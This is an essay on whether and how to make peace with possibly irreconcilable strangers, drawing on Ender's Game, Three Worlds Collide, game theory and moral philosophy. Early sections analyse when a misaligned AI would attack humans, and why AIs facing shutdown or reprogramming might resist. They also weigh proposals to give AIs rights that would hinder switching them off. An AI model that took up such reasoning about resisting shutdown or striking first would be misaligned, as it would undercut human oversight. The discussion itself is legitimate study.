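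If a paperclip maximizer had to choose between mining an asteroid and digging up a city, and the asteroid would yield slightly fewer paperclips, it would dig up the city unless we gave it a reason not to. It would be dangerous because it had a use for everything we need and might be strong enough to take it. It would be hard to find something to offer that it would value more than our cities.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that law could help with AI systems that are at least as capable as humans and have goals that conflict with ours. Under present law, a company owns its AI and can switch it off or reprogram it, so the AI has little to lose by fighting. They represent the conflict with these payoffs.

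| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Each gets 1,000, but would have got 3,000 if both had held back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard example in game theory.

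A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs a right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough either, because it would help AIs only at humans' expense, so AIs would expect humans to take it back.

They propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, more than either could get from a surprise attack. Courts could enforce each deal because it is small, and the prospect of more deals would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

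The result depends on how patient the two sides are. Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting*, valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But if each deal counts for 1% less than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300. For peace to be worth more than 5,000, the discount would have to be less than 0.06% per deal. If each deal brought larger gains, the two sides could be less patient. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that attacking remains the best response to an expected attack, even for patient agents. Fear could therefore still cause a war.

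Trade also requires humans to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein rely here on *comparative advantage*, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. Suppose a paperclip maximiser's robot can make 1,000 paperclips an hour. It could clean a rack of computers in six minutes, but it would then make 100 fewer paperclips. A person takes an hour to clean the rack and charges metal worth 30 paperclips. The AI gains 70 paperclips by hiring the person, and would gain more if the robot got faster at making them.

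A commenter on the LessWrong post *Comparative Advantage and AI* objects that comparative advantage shows that trading is better than leaving the other party alone, but not that it is better than killing them and taking what they own. If a person lives on land where a factory could make 200 paperclips an hour, the AI would gain more by taking the land than by having the person do its cleaning, which would save it 70, unless seizing the land took a lot of resources.

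Another commenter, on *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage*, points out that, unlike a human, an AI doesn't have a fixed amount of labour. If it could build and run another robot to clean the racks for less than 30 paperclips an hour, it would have no reason to hire anyone.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put two further problems to Salib. AIs might pay wages too low for people to live on, and explaining a task to a human might take an AI more effort than doing it itself. Salib agreed that both could happen. Filan also suggested that humans might attack early because they expected AIs to overpower them later, and that AIs might attack earlier still to prevent this. Salib said we should be "medium worried" about first strikes. He accepted that if both sides could see that trade would soon stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now.

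Salib and Goldstein also accept that a powerful enough AI would gain nothing from trade. It would have to be able to defeat humans with almost no losses, before they could destroy anything it wanted, or have so many resources that human help was never worth trading for. They think only an extremely powerful AI would meet either condition. The land example suggests that a weaker AI might also prefer conquest if it needed the same things as humans and had a good chance of taking them.

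Rights might also make an AI harder to stop. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, warns that even partial legal protection would interfere with switching AIs off, testing them and confining them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances rights against one another and could permit an off-switch as long as the AI received due process. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AIs should permanently own the computing resources they need to exist. It argues that even a superintelligent AI would have reasons to keep such an agreement, including protection from other AIs. An AI with no serious rivals would need that protection less.

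All these disputes are about what a paperclip maximiser could gain or lose by dealing with us. It might kill everyone, but its values don't rule out a settlement. If we were strong enough, or had enough to offer, it would make a deal with us.

Present AI systems may not have stable values at all. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues had 23 language models choose within pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, and concluded that the models had coherent values. The choices were 97% consistent when the researchers swapped the order of the options. But *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and in long ones. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to predict which emoji belonged with a tweet, and repeated each question five times. The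 models answered over half the questions inconsistently, although they were highly consistent on a maths task. Choosing an emoji is a poor test of values, and newer models may behave differently. Still, if a model's preferences change with the form of the question, it is hard to say which preferences we would be bargaining with. None of these results is evidence that a present system has values strictly opposed to ours.

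### Soares on alien civilisations

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI. In 2022 he guessed that evolved aliens would have more in common with us than a misaligned AI would, because a similar process shaped their values. Like Millidge, he thinks humans became kind partly because our ancestors couldn't calculate exactly when kindness would benefit them. He is especially unsure how many other species have had a similar history.

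He tentatively guesses that most aliens would not be happy to meet us. Many would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and a smaller number would be friendly. He imagines ant-people who long to kill humans and lay eggs in their bodies, but keep a treaty because humans are well armed. He compares their lack of remorse to that of the buggers in *Ender's Game*, though the buggers did regret their invasions. The ant-people would pass the tests of understanding and settlement without ever sharing our values.

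Soares doesn't expect serious wars between spacefaring aliens and humans who have a superintelligent AI on their side, whatever the two species value. He expects both to have reached the limits of technology by the time they meet. He thinks neither could then destroy the other without using a lot of resources, and that each could get more by trading than by fighting.

He also asks what would happen if a randomly chosen alien species controlled our part of the universe and developed its values as far as it wished. He thinks the result would probably be much better than an empty universe but much worse than what humans could achieve. He puts the chance that something deliberately makes the universe as bad as possible by human standards at less than 0.5%, and he thinks even futures worse than an empty universe are fairly rare.

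Soares calls his figures rough and unstable, and says it is hard to be confident after seeing only one intelligent species. The figures depend partly on his view that consciousness was something of an accident of our evolution, but he doesn't give his full argument for it. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at one to two or one to three, and gives a one in four chance that his thinking about this contains huge mistakes. If consciousness is common, he expects both very good and very bad futures to be more likely, because aliens who share some of our concerns are better able to produce what we love or hate most.

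Soares's estimate of how much value humans would lose under alien rule also depends on values being fragile. Carlsmith suspects they are fragile mainly when agents pursue a goal to the extreme. If most aliens have many aims and pursue them in moderation, we might like their worlds better than Soares expects.

The prediction of peace depends on the two sides being about equally strong. The Superhappies in *Three Worlds Collide*, for example, were strong enough to impose their terms. If we met a species that strong before our technology had matured, Soares's argument for trade would give us little protection. Neither equal strength nor trade would help against a species whose values were the exact opposite of ours. Soares's low estimate for the worst futures doesn't rule out such a species, because it might exist without ever gaining control of anything.

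## How should one act towards an agent who may be varelse?

The humans in Card's novels destroyed all the buggers except one dormant queen because they wrongly thought that no peace was possible. Anyone who meets a dangerous stranger risks making that mistake or the opposite one, trusting a stranger who would never have made peace. They usually have to act before they can know which mistake they are closer to making.

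### Real and illusory conflicts

Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, says that analysts of most foreign policy disputes should first ask where the hostility comes from. It may come from a real incompatibility, in which one side can't get what it wants unless the other goes without. Or the incompatibility may be partly illusory, because each side is only trying to protect itself and the other mistakes this for aggression.

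What will help depends on the agent's motives. If a government wants nuclear weapons because it fears an attack, threats will confirm its fear and make it want the weapons more. But conciliation may encourage a government that wants to expand. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on Jervis's work call these the spiral model and the deterrence model, and warn that a policy suited to one case can make the other worse.

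Many conflicts are mixed. Japan's leaders in the 1930s wanted to control the raw materials of China and Southeast Asia so that Japan could survive the war they expected with the West. Their motive was security, but Jervis finds it hard to think of anything the West could have done to make them feel secure. He also points out that two sides' goals may be reconcilable at one stage of a conflict and not at another.

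People tend to judge these cases in their own favour. The economist Kenneth Boulding observed in 1959 that most nations think their enemies are more hostile to them than they are to their enemies. Jervis says American officials remember that North Korea broke a 1994 agreement but don't appreciate how far their own country broke it too. A common argument for belligerence is that a tough policy will cause a war only if the other side wants one, in which case conciliation would fail anyway. Jervis thinks this was true of Hitler, but that we should be suspicious of the argument because leaders have used it so often to justify themselves.

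### Making an enemy

Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, argued in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that states learn to be enemies. He imagines two strangers meeting. One makes a gesture, the other guesses what it means and responds, and the first interprets the response. After enough of these exchanges, each has firm expectations about the other. Wendt thinks that if aliens contacted us, we would be alert but wouldn't assume an attack, and that much would depend on how we read their first gesture.

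In a later book, Wendt describes an enemy as someone who we believe denies our right to exist and won't limit their violence towards us. If we believe this of a stranger, we will prepare for the worst and perhaps strike first. The stranger then sees us behaving as an enemy would, and has good reason to do the same. Demosthenes said that the difference between raman and varelse lies in the creature judging, and on Wendt's account that judgement can also come true.

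Misunderstanding can't explain every enemy. A paperclip maximiser would want our iron however we treated it. Even when hostility does begin with a misunderstanding, friendliness doesn't reliably end it. Boulding thought that when one nation likes another that hates it, persistent kindness sometimes wins the other over, but constant rebuffs more often turn the liking into hate.

### Were the three species sure they understood each other?

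*Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, a post on LessWrong, applies this worry to Yudkowsky's novella. The humans destroy a star because they think they know what the Superhappies want, but nobody asks how reliable that knowledge is. The Superhappies communicate through sex, and when they offer to "compromise", they may not mean what humans mean by the word. As a simple check, the post suggests that before negotiating, each species restate the others' position in its own words, and the others say how accurate the restatement is. Otherwise the crew can't tell a real conflict of values from a misunderstanding in which everyone is too confident.

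A reply to the post says this avoids the dilemma, much as asking whether the trolley has brakes avoids the trolley problem. The story is a thought experiment about values that really do conflict. The reply adds that the translator in the story is practically a superintelligent AI, and that the same doubt would apply to any two minds, including two humans.

The reply is right about the novella's purpose. Yudkowsky can stipulate that the translation is accurate, just as a philosopher can stipulate that the trolley won't stop. But nobody can stipulate that a real stranger has been translated accurately, so anyone who uses the story as a guide to real conflicts still needs the check. It would have been a very small burden on the crew compared with the loss of lives on Huygens. The check has limits, though, because a deceptive stranger could approve a false restatement.

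### When would it make sense to strike first?

Suppose we have to choose between destroying a stranger and holding back. Let p be the chance that the stranger is irreconcilable, meaning that no settlement with it is possible. If it is irreconcilable and we hold back, the loss is L. If it isn't and we destroy it, the loss is M. Holding back then has an expected loss of pL, and striking has an expected loss of (1 − p)M. Striking is better only if

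pL > (1 − p)M, which is the same as p > M/(L + M).

If L and M are both 100, we should strike only if p is above 50%. If M is 25, the threshold falls to 20%. If we ignore the strangers' lives and count only the trade we would miss, M might be 1, and a chance of just over 1% would be enough. The result depends heavily on whose losses we count.

L depends on the stranger's power as well as its values. A species that wanted to exterminate us but couldn't leave its planet would be as irreconcilable as any other, but L would be close to zero.

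The formula also applies only if a strike always works. Suppose it has only an 80% chance of success, and that after a failed strike even a peaceable stranger would destroy us. With L and M both at 100, striking now has an expected loss of 20 if the stranger is irreconcilable and 100 if it isn't. The threshold rises from 50% to about 56%.

The stranger can do the same calculation about us. If two peaceful species each put the chance that the other is irreconcilable at 25%, and each strikes whenever that chance is above 20%, they will go to war. A low threshold makes a species more dangerous to everyone it meets, even if it seems cautious to that species.

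### Waiting, separating and containing

There are usually more than two options. Suppose p is 60% and both losses are 100, so that striking at once has an expected loss of 40 and holding back has one of 60. Now suppose we could watch the stranger for a year and then judge correctly 90% of the time, whichever kind of stranger it is. If we acted on that judgment, there would be a 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% chance that we wrongly trust an irreconcilable stranger and a 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% chance that we wrongly destroy a peaceable one. The expected loss would be only 10.

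Waiting gives an irreconcilable stranger time to attack. In this example, though, waiting is better than striking at once unless such a stranger would have more than about a 56% chance of destroying us during the year. If we hold back and survive, we can still change our minds, which we can't do after destroying a species.

We might also contain the stranger. Suppose containment causes a loss of 5 whatever the stranger is like, and leaves a 10% chance that an irreconcilable one will break out and destroy us. The table gives the expected loss from each option.

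| Chance that the stranger is irreconcilable | Hold back | Contain | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 5.2 | 98 |
| 30% | 30 | 8 | 70 |
| 60% | 60 | 11 | 40 |
| 90% | 90 | 14 | 10 |

Without the option of containment, striking was the better choice whenever p was above 50%. With it, we should strike only if p is above about 86%, and do nothing only if p is below about 6%.

These numbers are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate p for a kind of stranger nobody has met. Our actions may also change p. A blockade we intend as a precaution may look like the start of a war to the species inside it, and Wendt's process could then turn a peaceful stranger into an enemy.

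Separation is less threatening where there is enough room. The buggers had already decided to leave Earth alone, so the humans could have had peace by staying home. In the "True Ending" of *Three Worlds Collide*, the Confessor also chooses separation, but this kills most of the people on Huygens.

We can protect ourselves from an agent who may be varelse without hating it. Carlsmith discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but the bears didn't have to see him that way. With a fence, he could still have loved them while guarding against the possibility that they would attack him.

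### Killing someone who isn't to blame

Suppose we have judged correctly that the stranger will kill us unless we kill it, and that it would refuse anything we could offer. It may still not be to blame, because it may have had no more say in its values than a tiger has.

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner on being attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Stirner thought that both he and the tiger were in the right. Williams says that if visitors from space proposed to eat us, it would be crazy to debate whether they had a right to.

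Other philosophers have looked for a justification. Robert Nozick (1974) imagined that somebody throws an innocent man down a well while you are at the bottom. The falling man will crush you and survive unless you first disintegrate him with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that you may fire because he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed, even though he isn't at fault. Michael Otsuka replied that the man isn't doing anything, so he is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander, and that you may not kill a bystander to save yourself.

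Unlike the falling man, an intelligent varelse chooses to attack. But if no reasoning could have led it to want anything else, someone who shares Otsuka's view might doubt that it is morally responsible for the attack. Korsgaard would presumably say that it is, because she thinks its own reasons commit it to valuing us. On Thomson's view, we could defend ourselves whether or not it is responsible.

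Even a clear right of self-defence has limits. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, compares two cases. If five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five if that is the only way to survive. If you are dying and could reach the hospital in time only by running over five people in the road, you may not. The permission covers those who threaten you, and a hostile species may have many members who don't, such as the Babyeaters' children. So even if a species' leaders are varelse, that wouldn't justify destroying its planet if we could stop them another way.

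### Is Ender innocent?

Ender destroys a planet while believing he is playing a simulation. In *Creating the Innocent Killer* (2004), the science fiction writer John Kessel accuses Card of arranging this so that a hero can commit genocide without guilt.

Kessel finds the same pattern in Ender's fights with two bullies. Each bully attacks first, no adult helps, and Ender keeps fighting after he has won to prevent a second attack. Both boys die, but Card hides this from Ender and from the reader, who learns of the first death about 240 pages after it happens. By then, other characters have repeatedly said that Ender is good. Kessel thinks the novels also focus our attention on how much Ender suffers from killing rather than on those he kills.

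In *Speaker for the Dead*, the followers of Ender's new religion hold that good and evil lie in the motive and "not at all in the act". When a student objects that the buggers are dead whatever Ender knew, Ender decides she is really afraid of strangers. Kessel complains that the novel never considers whether she might be right.

Card had answered an earlier critic, Elaine Radford, who compared Ender to Hitler. He said he meant Ender to be Hitler's opposite, since Hitler intended to exterminate people and Ender did not. The humans in the novel thought they were destroying an invader's ability to make war, and didn't understand what the death of the hive queen would do. Kessel also rejects Radford's comparison, but he finds this answer evasive. The commanders knew that the buggers fought as if they had a single mind and that the weapon could turn a whole planet to dust, and they had chosen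 Ender because he kept attacking opponents he had already beaten.

The best defence of Card is that an act can be terrible even when the person who did it was deceived and so isn't to blame. Card never presents the destruction of the buggers as good. Patheos' *‘Ender’s Game,’ Genocide, and Moral Culpability* points out that Ender is appalled by what he has done, and more so when he learns that the buggers had been trying to contact him. *The Importance of Being Ender* (2013), a blog post, argues that the story has to set what Ender meant beside what he did: he "meant to end a war; he actually ended a world". Ender spends much of the rest of his life trying to make up for it, which would make little sense if only motives mattered.

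That defence works for Ender, but not for his religion's doctrine, which leaves him nothing to regret. In a 2009 postscript, Kessel accepts that intentions affect how much we should blame someone, and says he objects only to the claim that only intentions do.

The defence doesn't help the commanders either, because nobody deceived them about the simulation. They had to judge whether the buggers were irreconcilable, and we can ask how carefully they did it. Someone who is about to destroy a species has a duty to find out whether he needs to, so a commander who estimated p carelessly would be at fault even if he sincerely wanted to save humanity.

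### Which side are you on?

The size of M depends on how much a stranger's life should count compared with a human one. Williams defends giving humans special weight. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Williams answers that it needn't involve any claim that humans matter more to the universe. He thinks nothing matters to the universe, and human beings are more important to us.

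Williams tests this with a story about aliens who are kind, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Humans split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters' slogan is "Defend humanity", and he thinks this is a proper ethical appeal, like a people's appeal to defend its culture. Loyalty to our species is a value we already have. We rarely notice it because no other animal on Earth can be loyal to its species in the same way.

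Some collaborators may reply that we should follow only principles that any rational being could accept. Williams thinks such principles might not tell two very different species how to live together, and might offer them at most a non-aggression pact at a distance. If the two species had to share a world, the aliens might conclude that our prejudices were incurable and that everyone would be better off without us. Williams doesn't see how collaborators who objected could be sure that their objection wasn't one more prejudice. He says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

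This gives humans a reason to resist the Superhappies even if they lose the argument about pain, but it doesn't establish what they may do to win. Williams accepts that appeals to group loyalty often come with lies and violence, and that critics of speciesism are often right about how we treat particular animals. An alien can also be loyal to its own species, and loyalty on both sides doesn't rule out a treaty.

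Carlsmith applies the tradition of liberal tolerance to alien values. He imagines a human sect whose members are kind and law-abiding but want to spend all their money on making paperclips. Their neighbours might find this pointless, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. He thinks we should usually treat a peaceful alien civilisation of paperclip makers the same way, even if we were strong enough to take its factories and use them for something better.

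Carlsmith then supposes that the sect grows rich by honest means until it controls most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a large and secure share, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste. Still, he thinks that competing with the sect for unclaimed galaxies is very different from resisting an invader, and doesn't justify the same violence. The more differences in values we accept as grounds for force, the more we invite either constant fighting or a world in which everyone has the same values.

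He doesn't extend this restraint to murderers, slave owners or sadists who want a private torture chamber, and he says liberal societies need enough power to defend themselves against aggressors. He admits that drawing these lines relies on particular human values, so the liberal tradition isn't neutral. It may also not be enough for a good future, since a world could respect everyone's property and still lose all love and joy.

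A commenter on the essay, who takes no firm position, lists reasons some people doubt that such boundaries would last. Future weapons might make attack much easier than defence. An AI that wanted allies could make copies of itself instead of earning anyone's trust. Carlsmith's practical argument for restraint does depend on the two sides having roughly comparable power, at least for a time. His moral argument applies whatever the balance of power, because he thinks another agent's wish not to be killed is itself a reason not to kill it.

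Williams and Carlsmith would both fight an alien that was trying to eat us. They disagree about agents who aren't attacking anyone. Carlsmith thinks that if we come to share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally, excluding them from power just because they aren't human would be speciesism. Williams thinks that being human can by itself be a reason to favor someone.

The Superhappies are a harder case for Carlsmith. Liberals don't let parents torture their children behind closed doors, and the Superhappies think human parents do something like that whenever they let a child suffer preventable pain. To keep them out, Carlsmith would have to show that ordinary childhood pain isn't abuse, using standards the Superhappies don't share, whereas Williams wouldn't need to convince them.

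Neither argument gives us a reason to spare a true varelse that is attacking us. The restraint Carlsmith recommends protects strangers who would respect a boundary, and respecting a boundary is already a kind of settlement. Here, that restraint mainly keeps us from treating an agent as varelse merely because we find its aims worthless.

### Settlements that we should refuse

An agent that will make a deal isn't varelse, but the deal may still be wrong to accept. The pure sadist and his prisoner would both gain if he freed her for a ransom that paid for hurting two other people, but the deal would be monstrous.

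In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a compromise *rotten* if it sets up or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of systematic cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the American founders' agreement to accept slavery in order to form a union. Margalit generally favours compromise, and thinks we should often accept an unjust peace. But he holds that we should refuse rotten compromises whatever the consequences.

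The 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, is a less obvious example. Margalit thinks it was rotten mainly because it was made with Hitler. An agreement to move a border might have been tolerable with another leader, but Hitler rejected the basis of morality, the idea that all human beings share a common humanity. By contrast, Margalit defends Churchill's alliance with Stalin against Hitler, even though Stalin's rule was terrible.

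Margalit's rule, which holds "whatever the consequences", is hard to accept if following it would mean the end of humanity. Suppose a much stronger species offered to spare us if we helped it enslave another. Under the rule, we would have to refuse, even if the stronger species would then kill us and enslave the others without our help. Someone who judged only by results would say our refusal had saved nobody. Margalit could answer that we are responsible for what we agree to take part in. His rule is easier to follow when we can simply leave a cruel regime alone, because a country that doesn't invade its neighbour hasn't promised to help it.

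In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asks what decent societies may do about regimes that reject any fair terms. He argues that liberal societies should tolerate non-liberal ones that are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members. He calls a regime an *outlaw state* if it refuses to follow reasonable rules between peoples and treats its own interests as reason enough for war. He allows other societies to fight such a state in self-defence, but not to gain wealth or territory, and to intervene in grave cases to stop it from violating human rights.

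An outlaw state isn't varelse either. It goes to war when it expects to gain, so others can deter it or offer it something better, and Rawls hopes that it will eventually join the peoples who keep the rules. He therefore wants its opponents to fight in a way that makes a later peace possible. They should distinguish its leaders from its soldiers and civilians, and respect the human rights of all of them. If a whole species were varelse, no later peace would be possible, so this reason for restraint would not apply. But its young and its prisoners might still be no threat to anyone, and then killing them would need some justification other than self-defence.
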